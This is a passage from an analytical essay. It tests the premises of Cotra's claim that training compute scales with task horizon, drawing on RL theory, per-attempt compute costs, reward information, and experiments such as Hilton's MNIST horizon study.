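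Next, she argued that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting every parameter after each batch of examples, learns far too slowly. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players practise for a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI Five needed 7,000. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, and she doubted that they could hand-design a replacement that would match people.

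The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaStar started training with almost no knowledge, while a baby, as Cotra says elsewhere in her report, may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language. This starting point may explain much of why humans seem to learn quickly. A model already trained on a large part of the internet also has a good starting point, and needs far fewer examples of a new task than an untrained one. But this objection supports Cotra's argument, because the starting point also had to be produced, by evolution in humans and by a very large training run in the model.

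Cotra concluded from this that training would have to produce the ability to learn, as evolution did in animals. Gradient descent would slowly find a model that could then learn quickly by some internal method. To estimate the horizon for this kind of training, she looked at how long evolution took to get its feedback. Animals can learn complicated things over long periods, such as dogs that take months to learn to guide blind people or herd sheep. If natural selection shaped that ability, it did so through differences in how many offspring animals left, and a generation lasted several months to several years over the relevant stretch of evolutionary history. Cotra took this as a reason to expect that it would take subjective months or years to tell which of two similar models learns better. She called this a "naive" default and listed several reasons why the true horizon might be shorter.

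This is the weakest step. Natural selection gets one result per lifetime because it can respond only to reproduction, but a researcher can give two models the same unfamiliar game and see after an hour which has learned more. Cotra uses that one-hour horizon in her video game example, and she mentions less noisy measures of fitness as an obvious way to improve on natural selection. Generation times would be the right guide only if selecting for the ability to master a game in an hour didn't also produce the ability to master a profession over months. That may be true, but we can't tell from the evolutionary record, because animals that learned well over months presumably also learned well over hours.

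Another doubt is that everything evolution learned must fit in the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes, far less than 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If a developer needed only enough long trials to set as many parameters as the genome has bytes, Cotra's median would fall from 10³⁸ FLOP to about 3 × 10³³, even with horizons of 1 to 32 years. She was sceptical of this lower figure. Mice have about as much genetic information as people do, and by the same reasoning a model that learns new video games should have cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2020, yet nobody had produced one.

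### Learning within a prompt

Language models already do a form of meta-learning. If a prompt describes an invented word or an unfamiliar task and gives a few examples, the model will often use the word or do the task correctly without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 could do this in 2020. Cotra noted this ability but gave it little weight, because a person would understand the tasks from the description alone and finish them in under a minute. She would expect a model with a short training horizon to handle such tasks.

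The way GPT-3 acquired the ability is harder to reconcile with her argument. It learned by predicting text, with feedback on every token, rather than from long learning sessions scored only at the end. For example, a training document might contain 10,000 tokens of rules for an unfamiliar board game, followed by a commentary on a match. A model that learns the rules as it reads will predict the commentary better, so training strengthens whatever in the model lets it learn them. At 5 tokens per subjective second, this learning takes up to half an hour, but the feedback comes several times a second. A model can therefore learn something over a long period without its developer having to wait that long to find out whether it learns well.

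Models have since gone well beyond one-minute tasks. METR's tasks of several hours typically involve debugging a complex system, and a model has to learn how that system works as it goes along. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. If most of its training was still text prediction and short exercises, as the AI Futures Project's guess about models of that period implies, short trials can teach a model to learn over the equivalent of hours. But learning how one program works is easier than learning a new trade, and the model may have recognised much of what it found from its training.

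There was also some evidence that models hit a ceiling. According to the AI Futures Project, people usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, but a model's scores levelled off when it was given extra time on a task beyond its time horizon. We would expect this if models could use what they already knew but couldn't keep building on what they had just learned. It could also come from other failings, such as losing track of a long attempt. Later models reach their ceilings on longer tasks than earlier ones did.

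The longest attempts in Zhang's survey exceed 500,000 tokens, or about 28 subjective hours. That is in the middle of Cotra's medium range and still far below her long range, which begins at 5 million tokens. A subjective year is about 160 million tokens. Text prediction also gives frequent corrections only where there is text to predict, and few documents record someone's progress and mistakes through months of learning a new field. Learning within a prompt thus undermines the general claim that meta-learning requires long horizons, but whether it extends to learning over subjective months is an open question.

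When Filan asked Cotra in 2021 what would change her mind, she proposed an experiment using a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which a good player may need an hour to solve a level and gets no score until then. Researchers would make enough levels to train a model on and measure how much compute it needed to become good. If the model needed much less than a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour implies, Cotra would put a lot more weight on short horizons for everything else. She said nobody had yet studied effective horizon length directly.

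## What one training attempt on a long task costs and teaches

Premise 2 is that the compute for one attempt rises at least in proportion to the length of the task. Longer attempts do use more compute, and they also give the developer less feedback per unit of compute, fail more often and can take days to finish. The resources needed for a useful attempt may therefore rise much faster than its length.

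### The compute for one attempt

During RL, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. After the attempt, the training procedure usually runs the whole text through the model again and computes how to adjust the parameters, which takes another 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the same as in pretraining. The total is about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 × 49 billion × 1,000 = 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an attempt of 1 million tokens takes 3.9 × 10¹⁷. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens. The same compute would cover about 25 million attempts of a million tokens each, which would yield 25 million verdicts, one per attempt, instead of 33 trillion corrections, one per token.

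These figures leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to earlier ones. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every token before it, so later tokens take more compute. A conventional model that also has 49 billion parameters, in 61 layers each 8,192 numbers wide, needs about 98 billion FLOP to generate a token, plus 2 million FLOP (4 × 61 × 8,192) for every earlier token. Attention uses more compute than the rest of the work after about 49,000 tokens, and 20 times as much by the millionth token.

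| Length of attempt | FLOP without attention | FLOP for attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 million tokens | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ |

An attempt 1,000 times longer therefore takes this model about 11,000 times more compute. Developers can avoid much of the increase beyond 1,000 times. DeepSeek's model compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries, and in some layers it attends to only a selection of those entries. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, although it uses more parameters.

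*Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the founders of the RL company General Reasoning, describes another method, called compaction. When the text reaches the model's limit, the model writes a summary and continues from it in a fresh context. If the conventional model did this every 100,000 tokens, a million-token attempt would take about 2,000 times as much compute as the short one, instead of 11,000 times.

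None of these methods removes the compute needed to generate each token, so the proportional part of premise 2 holds when length is measured in tokens. For very long tasks, that compute alone is large. Chengxi Taylor guesses that Andrew Wiles's years of reading and thinking about Fermat's Last Theorem would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A single attempt of 10 billion tokens by a model with 49 billion parameters would take 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 80 attempts would use as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

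FLOP counts also understate the monetary cost of generation. A chip can process many tokens of existing text at once, but it has to generate new ones in sequence, and it spends much of that time fetching data from memory. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this as a second inefficiency, in addition to scarce feedback.

The number of tokens in an attempt depends partly on when the developer cuts it off. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on tasks such as operating simulated apps. Raising the limit on the number of actions raised the success rate at first, but the rate then levelled off while the compute used kept growing. They then set the limit automatically, a little above the number of actions within which 90% of recent successful attempts had finished. This used up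 to 25% fewer tokens per training step and gave the best success rates of the methods they compared. A lower limit saves tokens when an agent needs 20 actions and is allowed 50, but it doesn't help when the task requires thousands.

### How much information a verdict carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit, and less if the developer could have guessed it. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the average is:

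Bits per attempt = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 10%, for example, a success provides 3.3 bits of information because it is surprising. But 90% of attempts fail, and each failure provides only 0.15 bits, so the average is 0.47 bits per attempt.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
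| 99% | 0.08 | 12 |

The length of the attempt appears nowhere in the formula, so a longer attempt costs more without yielding any more bits.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn only about 11 bits from seeing the next one, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

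For RL, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition. That gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks he used METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed the model about 16 million input and output tokens per task. He guessed that a million of those were output. Training on an attempt of that length would yield at most one bit, while pretraining on a million tokens would yield about 3 million bits. Ord concluded that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He cited the software engineer Steve Newman's remark that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

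The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about models that rarely succeed. Suppose a question has a one-token answer that the model gets right 0.1% of the time. If the developer shows it the answer, as in pretraining, the model receives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the developer only marks its guess right or wrong, it receives 0.011 bits on average, nearly 900 times less, even though both methods process one token. This gap doesn't depend on the length of the attempt. It shrinks as the model improves, and at a 50% success rate both methods give one bit. A model therefore has to become fairly good at a task by some other means before it can learn much from RL.

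### Why RL works anyway

RL seems to work better in practice than these figures suggest. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, it often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and ten can produce a clear gain. The essay's explanation is that RL and pretraining supply information about different things. Most of what a model learns from predicting a web page is irrelevant to repairing a program, whereas everything it learns from a verdict on a repair is relevant.

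A comparison within RL supports this. The essay reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well in practice than RL. Yet imitation gives a signal at every token, as pretraining does, so a simple count of bits would heavily favour it.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how little information an improvement can require. They froze a model with about 7 billion parameters and added 13 adjustable numbers that together occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. RL on 7,500 school-level mathematics problems, changing only those 13 numbers, raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The RL run made four attempts at each problem and went through the problems three times, so its 90,000 attempts supplied at most 90,000 bits of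 reward, and the changes that raised the score by 15 points fit in 208 bits.

The 208 bits may not have taught the model mathematics, since Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have met similar problems in pretraining. Elsewhere in their results, the model scores 88% on the same kind of problem before this training, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Their results on harder problems are more impressive. With 196 adjustable numbers, the average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40% to 53%, compared with 55% when RL could change every parameter.

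A few bits can be enough to select or sharpen an ability that a model already has, but they can't supply a large body of knowledge that it lacks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this limit and gives learning a language from scratch as an example of what RL could not do. For long tasks, the dispute therefore depends on how far a pretrained model is from being able to manage a month-long project. If it needs only better habits, such as checking its work and keeping to a plan, a modest number of verdicts might be enough. If it needs knowledge that nobody has written down, one bit per attempt is a severe constraint.

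Ord himself doubts that the number of bits alone determines how much a model learns, because it only sets an upper limit and some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guesses that learning from so few bits makes a model's abilities narrower. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects RL to produce deep ability in the areas developers train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining gave. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that RL doesn't generalise far, but adds that pretraining doesn't either, and only seems to because text covers so many subjects.

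There is less evidence on how much compute these arguments imply. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

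### More than one bit per attempt

Developers can get more information from an attempt by grading its parts separately instead of giving it a single pass or fail. In *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent reproduces published machine learning research, and a second model marks its code against a detailed list of requirements. If such a list had 100 independent items, each with an even chance of success, the marks would carry 100 bits. That is 100 times the maximum from a single pass or fail, but far less than the 3 million bits in a million tokens of pretraining. Ord notes that a numerical score could also carry more information, in theory 32 bits for a 32-bit number, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

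Another way is to train a model once on a few rewards that each take a lot of compute to obtain, then train another model to copy it. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match more than ten of them. That model wrote its own answers, and at every token DeepSeek compared its probabilities for all possible next tokens with a specialist's. This gave the final model a dense signal, but DeepSeek still had to train the specialists on sparse rewards first.

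In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and found that researchers consistently replace a single judgment at the end with signals at each step. They warn that researchers may be building the same assumptions about what counts as progress into both the training signals and the tests. A developer who rewards an agent for sensible-looking steps, and then tests it by counting such steps, could miss that the whole project had failed.

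### The search for a first success

An attempt yields even one bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. On long tasks it may almost never succeed. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Steps | Success rate at p = 0.99 | Attempts per success | Success rate at p = 0.999 | Attempts per success |
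|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 4 × 10⁴³ | 0.005% | 22,000 |

At 99% reliability per step, a task ten times longer can need more than 8,000 times as many attempts per success. If each step takes 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-step attempt is a million tokens long. With DeepSeek's 49 billion active parameters, each success would take 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the extra compute for attention. All the compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough for about 35 successes.

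Failures on this scale also give the usual algorithms almost nothing to learn from. GRPO compares the reward for each of several attempts at the same task with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model doesn't change. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success. Developers therefore often start with shorter or easier tasks.

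The calculation underestimates the chance of completing a long task because it counts every mistake as final. People doing long projects make mistakes constantly and fix most of them. If a model that errs on 1% of steps notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. That improvement depends on the model noticing its mistakes, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. In programming, a model can easily get such information by running its code and seeing the error, whereas a business strategy may show no sign of failure for months.

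Under this formula, the starting model also matters a lot, because a modest gain in reliability per step can turn a hopeless task into one where RL works well. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers now put great effort into an extra stage between pretraining and RL that trains the model to predict text resembling the work they want, partly to raise its success rate to a usable level.

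Ross Taylor's experience fits this account. In 2023 his team at Meta applied RL to the reasoning of Llama 2, which could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time. The model's math scores improved, but it didn't learn to think for longer or to go back over its work. DeepSeek-R1 later learned to do both with what he describes as essentially the same recipe. He attributes the difference to better starting models, longer context windows and more RL compute. His team never published the experiment, and its results can't separate the effects of these three factors.

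### Clock time

A developer with more chips can run more attempts at once, but can't make an experiment or software build finish sooner or a colleague reply faster. These waits are a problem for tasks that depend on events outside the model, but hardly matter if the model only thinks and writes. A month of work at human reading speed comes to 13 million tokens, which a model would produce in about 36 hours at 100 tokens per second.

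Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained KLong, their 106-billion-parameter agent for reproducing research. They first trained it to imitate attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This raised its average number of turns per task from 115 to 733 and its average running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9, while its score rose from 39 to 56 out of 100. Most of the turns came early, when the agent was reading and writing code, and later it spent much of its time running experiments. A full attempt could last more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for RL on complete tasks, so they cut attempts off after two hours, then four, then six. The score rose with each new limit, to 57, 59 and 63, though the later stages also benefited from the earlier training.

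Twelve-hour attempts slow RL down because each update needs attempts from a recent version of the model. If the developer waits for every attempt to finish before the next update, 1,000 updates take 500 days. Developers can instead keep updating the model while older versions of it are still working. In Taylor and Taylor's experience, training normally tolerates attempts that are up to eight updates out of date. At eight updates per 12 hours, 1,000 updates would take about 63 days.

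If each attempt lasts a month, 1,000 updates would take 83 years in sequence. With this overlap, they would take about 10 years, and 100 updates would take about one. More chips would let the developer base each update on more attempts, which might reduce the number of updates required, but each attempt would still take a month. The chips may sit idle during the wait, so it can add time and expense without adding training compute, and a forecast based only on FLOP would not account for the delay.

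Long attempts also need a lot of infrastructure besides the chips that run the model. An agent that writes and runs programs needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it can't damage anything else. Liu and colleagues' platform supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and a single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands. In KLong's training, the time limit made most attempts end at the same time, which overwhelmed the marking system while the machines that generate attempts sat idle. Liu and colleagues reduced this idle time by starting the next batch of attempts while the previous one was still being marked.

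Longer attempts are also more likely to be interrupted. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour, 89% of 12-hour attempts finish without an interruption, but fewer than one in a thousand month-long attempts do. DeepSeek saves each token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. Restarting from the beginning would waste compute and teach the model to favour short answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish.

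Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training a second model to predict how an unfinished attempt will turn out, and using its prediction as the reward. Taylor and Taylor acknowledge that these predictions introduce their own errors. A simulation can also shorten the wait. Their company's KellyBench test covers a year of betting on English football, but it uses past matches, so an agent doesn't have to wait for them to be played. This works because bets don't change the score of a match. Past records are less useful for simulating how to run a company, because they don't show how customers and competitors would have responded to decisions the company never made.

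## Whether longer horizons require more training examples

Premise 3 is that a model needs as many attempts at long tasks as at short ones. The main experiment on this question measures training in single steps, while the mathematical theory measures it in whole attempts, so their results are easy to misread. If a model needs 1,000 attempts at a task regardless of its length, it will take 100,000 steps when each attempt has 100 steps, and a million when each has 1,000. A number of steps that grows in proportion to task length therefore means that the number of attempts is constant, which is consistent with premise 3.

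### Later rewards as noise

In Hilton and colleagues' digit-labelling task, each label affects only its own reward, but an algorithm with a long horizon also gives the label some credit for later rewards. Those rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the label, so they add noise to the algorithm's estimate of how good the label was.

The researchers calculated how much noise this adds. The algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. Multiplying a random quantity by a number multiplies its variance, the usual measure of spread, by the square of that number, and the variances of independent quantities add up. As a multiple of the variance of one reward, the noise is therefore:

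γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²)

Their definition of the horizon, γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), is the same as γ = (h − 1)/(h + 1). Putting this into the formula gives:

Noise = (h − 1)²/4h = (h + 1/h − 2)/4

| Horizon h | γ | Noise, as a multiple of one reward's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 2.025 |
| 256 | 0.992 | 63.5 |

At h = 1 the algorithm counts only the label's own reward, so later rewards add no noise. At long horizons the noise is close to h/4, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles it. The algorithm can learn the average of the later rewards and subtract it, but their variation around that average remains.

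Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance by n. If each estimate has twice the variance, the algorithm needs twice as many of them for an equally precise average. Some variance remains even at h = 1, because the pictures differ and the model's guesses are partly random. The total variance is thus a fixed part plus a part that grows with h, and the number of samples should follow the same pattern:

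Samples needed ≈ a + b × h

The values of a and b depend on the model and the accuracy required. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives the same mechanism as the main theoretical reason to expect longer tasks to need proportionally more samples, but notes that other theoretical analyses reach different results.

### The digit-labelling experiment

Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the network saw a random digit and earned a reward of 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. For values of h from 1 to 256, they trained networks with about 62,000 to 32 million parameters on 34 million digits each. They counted how many digits each network needed to reach 99% accuracy.

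The number of digits needed was close to a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon length h. The fit was worse for larger models and for short horizons, where a slightly longer horizon sometimes reduced that number. The researchers suspect that a poorly tuned setting, such as the learning rate schedule, caused this.

They also fitted equations for the best model size at a given compute budget. With C in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), the best number of parameters is 1.586 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.7999 at h = 1 and 9.876 × 10⁸ × C^0.6553 at h = 256. Solving these equations and those for other horizons gives the budget at which 500,000 parameters is the best size for each horizon.

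| Horizon h | Training compute | Relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.4 |
| 64 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2.1 |
| 128 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2.3 |
| 256 | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4.0 |

A horizon 256 times longer raises the budget only about fourfold. Across the model sizes that both equations cover, the factor ranges from 2.2 for the smallest model to 4.8 for one with 987,000 parameters.

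Hilton and colleagues warn that they under-trained their larger models at long horizons, which probably made the fitted exponents for those horizons too low. The fourfold figure depends on those exponents. It is also an extrapolation, because the 500,000-parameter model would reach its best budget at h = 256 after about 67 million digits, twice as many as any run included. The smallest model's 2.2-fold increase is better supported, because that model would reach its best budget after about 22 million digits, within the length of the run. These budgets are the points at which a model of a given size makes the best use of compute, which isn't quite the same as how much compute it needs to reach a fixed accuracy.

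The effect is probably small in part because a model that is nearly always right earns nearly the same reward every time, so later rewards add little noise. In a simplified case, a model chooses between two labels and has the same chance of being right on every picture. By the variance formula, a horizon of 256 multiplies the number of samples needed for an equally precise update by about ten when the model is right 90% of the time, but by only 1.7 when it is right 99% of the time. Horizon length should therefore matter more on tasks that a model often fails, which include most ambitious long tasks.

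A straight line through the first and last budgets in the table can be extended to much longer horizons. On that line, the part proportional to h overtakes the fixed part at about h = 85. At h = 1 million, the compute is about 12,000 times as much as at h = 1, compared with a million times under strict proportionality. If the pattern held that far, the multiplier in Cotra's formula would be about 85 times smaller, but each further doubling of the horizon would still double the compute. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

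In the discussion under *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a reader asked whether the paper should raise or lower estimates for long-horizon tasks. Hilton replied that it depends on what the reader had expected. The training requirement is lower than it would be if it grew in proportion to horizon length, but the experiment leaves out sparse rewards, which might raise the requirement again.

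### What the digits leave out

The experiment isolates one difficulty of long tasks. Each digit is independent of the last, so early mistakes cannot spoil later work. The model also never has to search for a reward, since even random guessing is right a tenth of the time. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they did not study tasks where a model needs exploration or a curriculum to get any useful feedback.

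Their results for Dota 2 suggest how much these other difficulties could matter. To use compute efficiently, a model of the same size has to train about 2,000 times longer on one-against-one Dota 2 than on digits with h = 1. For comparison, earlier measurements of models that learn by prediction put the gap between small images and language at about 20 times. Hilton and colleagues suggest that Dota 2 has a longer horizon in a broad sense, which includes how late the rewards for new skills arrive.

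The explicit horizon probably accounts for only part of the gap. On the straight line above, a 2,000-fold increase in compute would require a horizon of about 170,000 steps, but OpenAI Five acted only about 20,000 times in an average full game. The slope could well be steeper for Dota 2 than for digits. But the two tasks also differ in what the model sees, how many actions it can choose from and how much there is to learn, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of horizon length.

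The experiment does support one feature of Cotra's formula, that horizon length acts as a multiplier and doesn't change the scaling exponent. If longer horizons also changed the exponent, the extra compute would grow with model size, and Cotra's model is enormous. The fitted exponents did change, from 0.80 to 0.66, but the researchers attribute at least part of this to the under-trained models. Zheng and colleagues, who tested their fits on larger runs, found nearly equal exponents of 0.44 and 0.43 for their two games, but they didn't vary the horizon. In one game the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew, and they concluded that scaling laws may not exist for every RL environment.

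### How many attempts the theory requires

Theorists usually study worlds small enough to write down as a table. Such a world has S states, and in each one the learner can take any of A actions. For each state and action, the table gives the probability of each possible next state. The learner starts without the table and makes attempts of H steps each. The standard question is how many attempts it needs to find a way of acting whose average total reward is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible.

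If each attempt has only one step, learning takes about SA/ε² attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the allowed error. With 20 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 attempts. The error is squared because averaging reduces noise slowly, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal noted that people find problems with long horizons very hard, yet in the best proofs the number of attempts needed hardly depended on the horizon, H. They suspected that a technical assumption made long horizons look easier than they are. Most proofs capped the reward for each step at 1/H, which rules out a task with one large reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the total reward, at 1, and conjectured that the number of attempts would then have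 to grow as some power of H.

The conjecture was wrong. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade found a method in 2020 that disproved it, according to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021). The number of attempts it needs grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H, so lengthening a task from 10 steps to 10 million multiplies that factor by 343 instead of by some power of a million.

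Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruining the whole task each time the learner takes it. Repeating it throughout a ten-step task rarely causes failure, but repeating it throughout a 1,000-step task ruins most attempts. The learner therefore needs a more precise estimate of each action's risk when the task is longer. But a 1,000-step attempt also gives it up to 1,000 chances to observe the action, so longer attempts supply the extra data, provided the same situations keep recurring.

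Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on H, but the number of attempts their method needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) reduced this growth to polynomial in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The newest result, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matches the one-step figure of SA/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and an added term that doesn't depend on H and matters less as ε shrinks.

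The formulas give very different results for the earlier example, in which each attempt takes a million steps. The table shows these results, again ignoring constants and most logarithms.

| Result | Attempts by its formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | SA/ε² | 10⁴ |
| A 2021 method with logarithmic dependence | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) × log H | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | About (SA)^S/ε⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
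| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 3 × 10¹³ |

The method that still depends on the logarithm of H, the number of steps in the task, has by far the best guarantee here. Removing that dependence settled a theoretical question, but even for a million-step task, the logarithm multiplies the number of examples in the older guarantee by only about 14.

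Long tasks still require more training compute than short ones. Li and colleagues note that any method needs a number of single steps at least proportional to H. Even if the number of attempts stays constant, compute therefore grows in proportion to H, as premises 2 and 3 imply. The theory refutes the more pessimistic view that longer tasks need more attempts as well as longer attempts.

### When longer tasks need fewer attempts

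Premise 3 can also fail in the other direction. If a model uses the same skill at every step, a longer task magnifies small differences in that skill. Suppose a change to the model raises its per-step reliability from 99% to 99.1%, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The table shows how many attempts a developer would need with each version for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error.

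| Steps per attempt | Success rates | Attempts with each version | Total steps with each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% and 99.1% | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 90.4% and 91.4% | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| 100 | 36.6% and 40.5% | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% and 0.012% | 114,000 | 114 million |

As task length increases from 1 to 100 steps, the number of attempts falls by a factor of sixty, and the total number of steps across all attempts less than doubles. At 1,000 steps, almost every attempt fails, and the total is over 900 times the total at 100 steps.

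This helps explain why the effect of length is hard to determine. A longer attempt is more informative if the model succeeds reasonably often and the task keeps using the same skills. It is much less informative if success is very rare, or if the decision that matters comes up only once in a project. Choosing which product to build may affect a company more than anything else it does that year, but the whole year provides only one example of that choice.

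### Assumptions behind the theory

When theorists cap the total reward at 1, they measure error as a share of the maximum reward. This is natural for a project that passes or fails, where ε = 0.1 means a success rate within ten percentage points of the best. It is less natural for a game that pays up to one point per step, because ε = 0.1 allows a loss of one point in ten steps or 100 points in 1,000. To come within one point of the best score in both games, the learner would need an ε 100 times smaller in the longer one, which would make 1/ε² 10,000 times larger.

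The assumption that the table is small is much stronger. In these results, the rules stay the same throughout an attempt. If the rules can change at every step, the learner effectively has to learn a new table for each step. Zhou and colleagues note that the number of attempts must then depend on H, and in their terms it is proportional to H. The total number of steps would grow with the square of H, which is faster than in Cotra's formula. A project that needs different knowledge at each stage lies somewhere between the two cases.

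For a language model, the state is all the text so far. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different texts, so a state practically never recurs, and the model can learn only by generalising from one state to similar ones. The number of possible states grows with the length of the task, so the formula depends on horizon length indirectly, through S.

Theoretical results on this kind of learning are mixed. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) lists methods for worlds with a simple linear structure in which the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of H. It adds a method with no dependence on H, for a learner that works from existing records and chooses among a finite number of candidate models of the world. But *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*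 (2019) proves that even a learner with good features, meaning numbers that summarise each state well, can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. Whether long tasks are feasible therefore depends on their structure, which nobody has described mathematically for a task like running a company.

Long horizons have also been a problem in practice for Q-learning, a family of algorithms that train a model to predict the total future reward of each action. The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that current versions don't readily scale to problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data, compute and time.

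The theory also leaves out the arithmetic done between attempts. The 2020 method that refuted the conjecture relies on a huge list of candidate ways of acting, at least one of which is nearly the best. A learner can judge many candidates from the same attempts, so the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But if the list has around (H/ε)^(SA) entries, a 1,000-step task in the small world above has 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates. Zhang and colleagues call the method computationally inefficient. Later methods need far less computation, but forecasting training compute still requires an estimate of that computation as well as the number of attempts.

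### Random exploration and Laidlaw's effective horizon

Most practical RL algorithms explore more or less at random, whereas efficient methods for problems small enough to store in a table explore systematically, by steering towards actions they haven't tried. For example, suppose a lock has 50 positions with three possible moves at each, and any wrong move ruins the attempt. Random moves open it about once in 7 × 10²³ attempts. A learner that recognises each position and remembers which moves it has tried there needs at most about 150 attempts.

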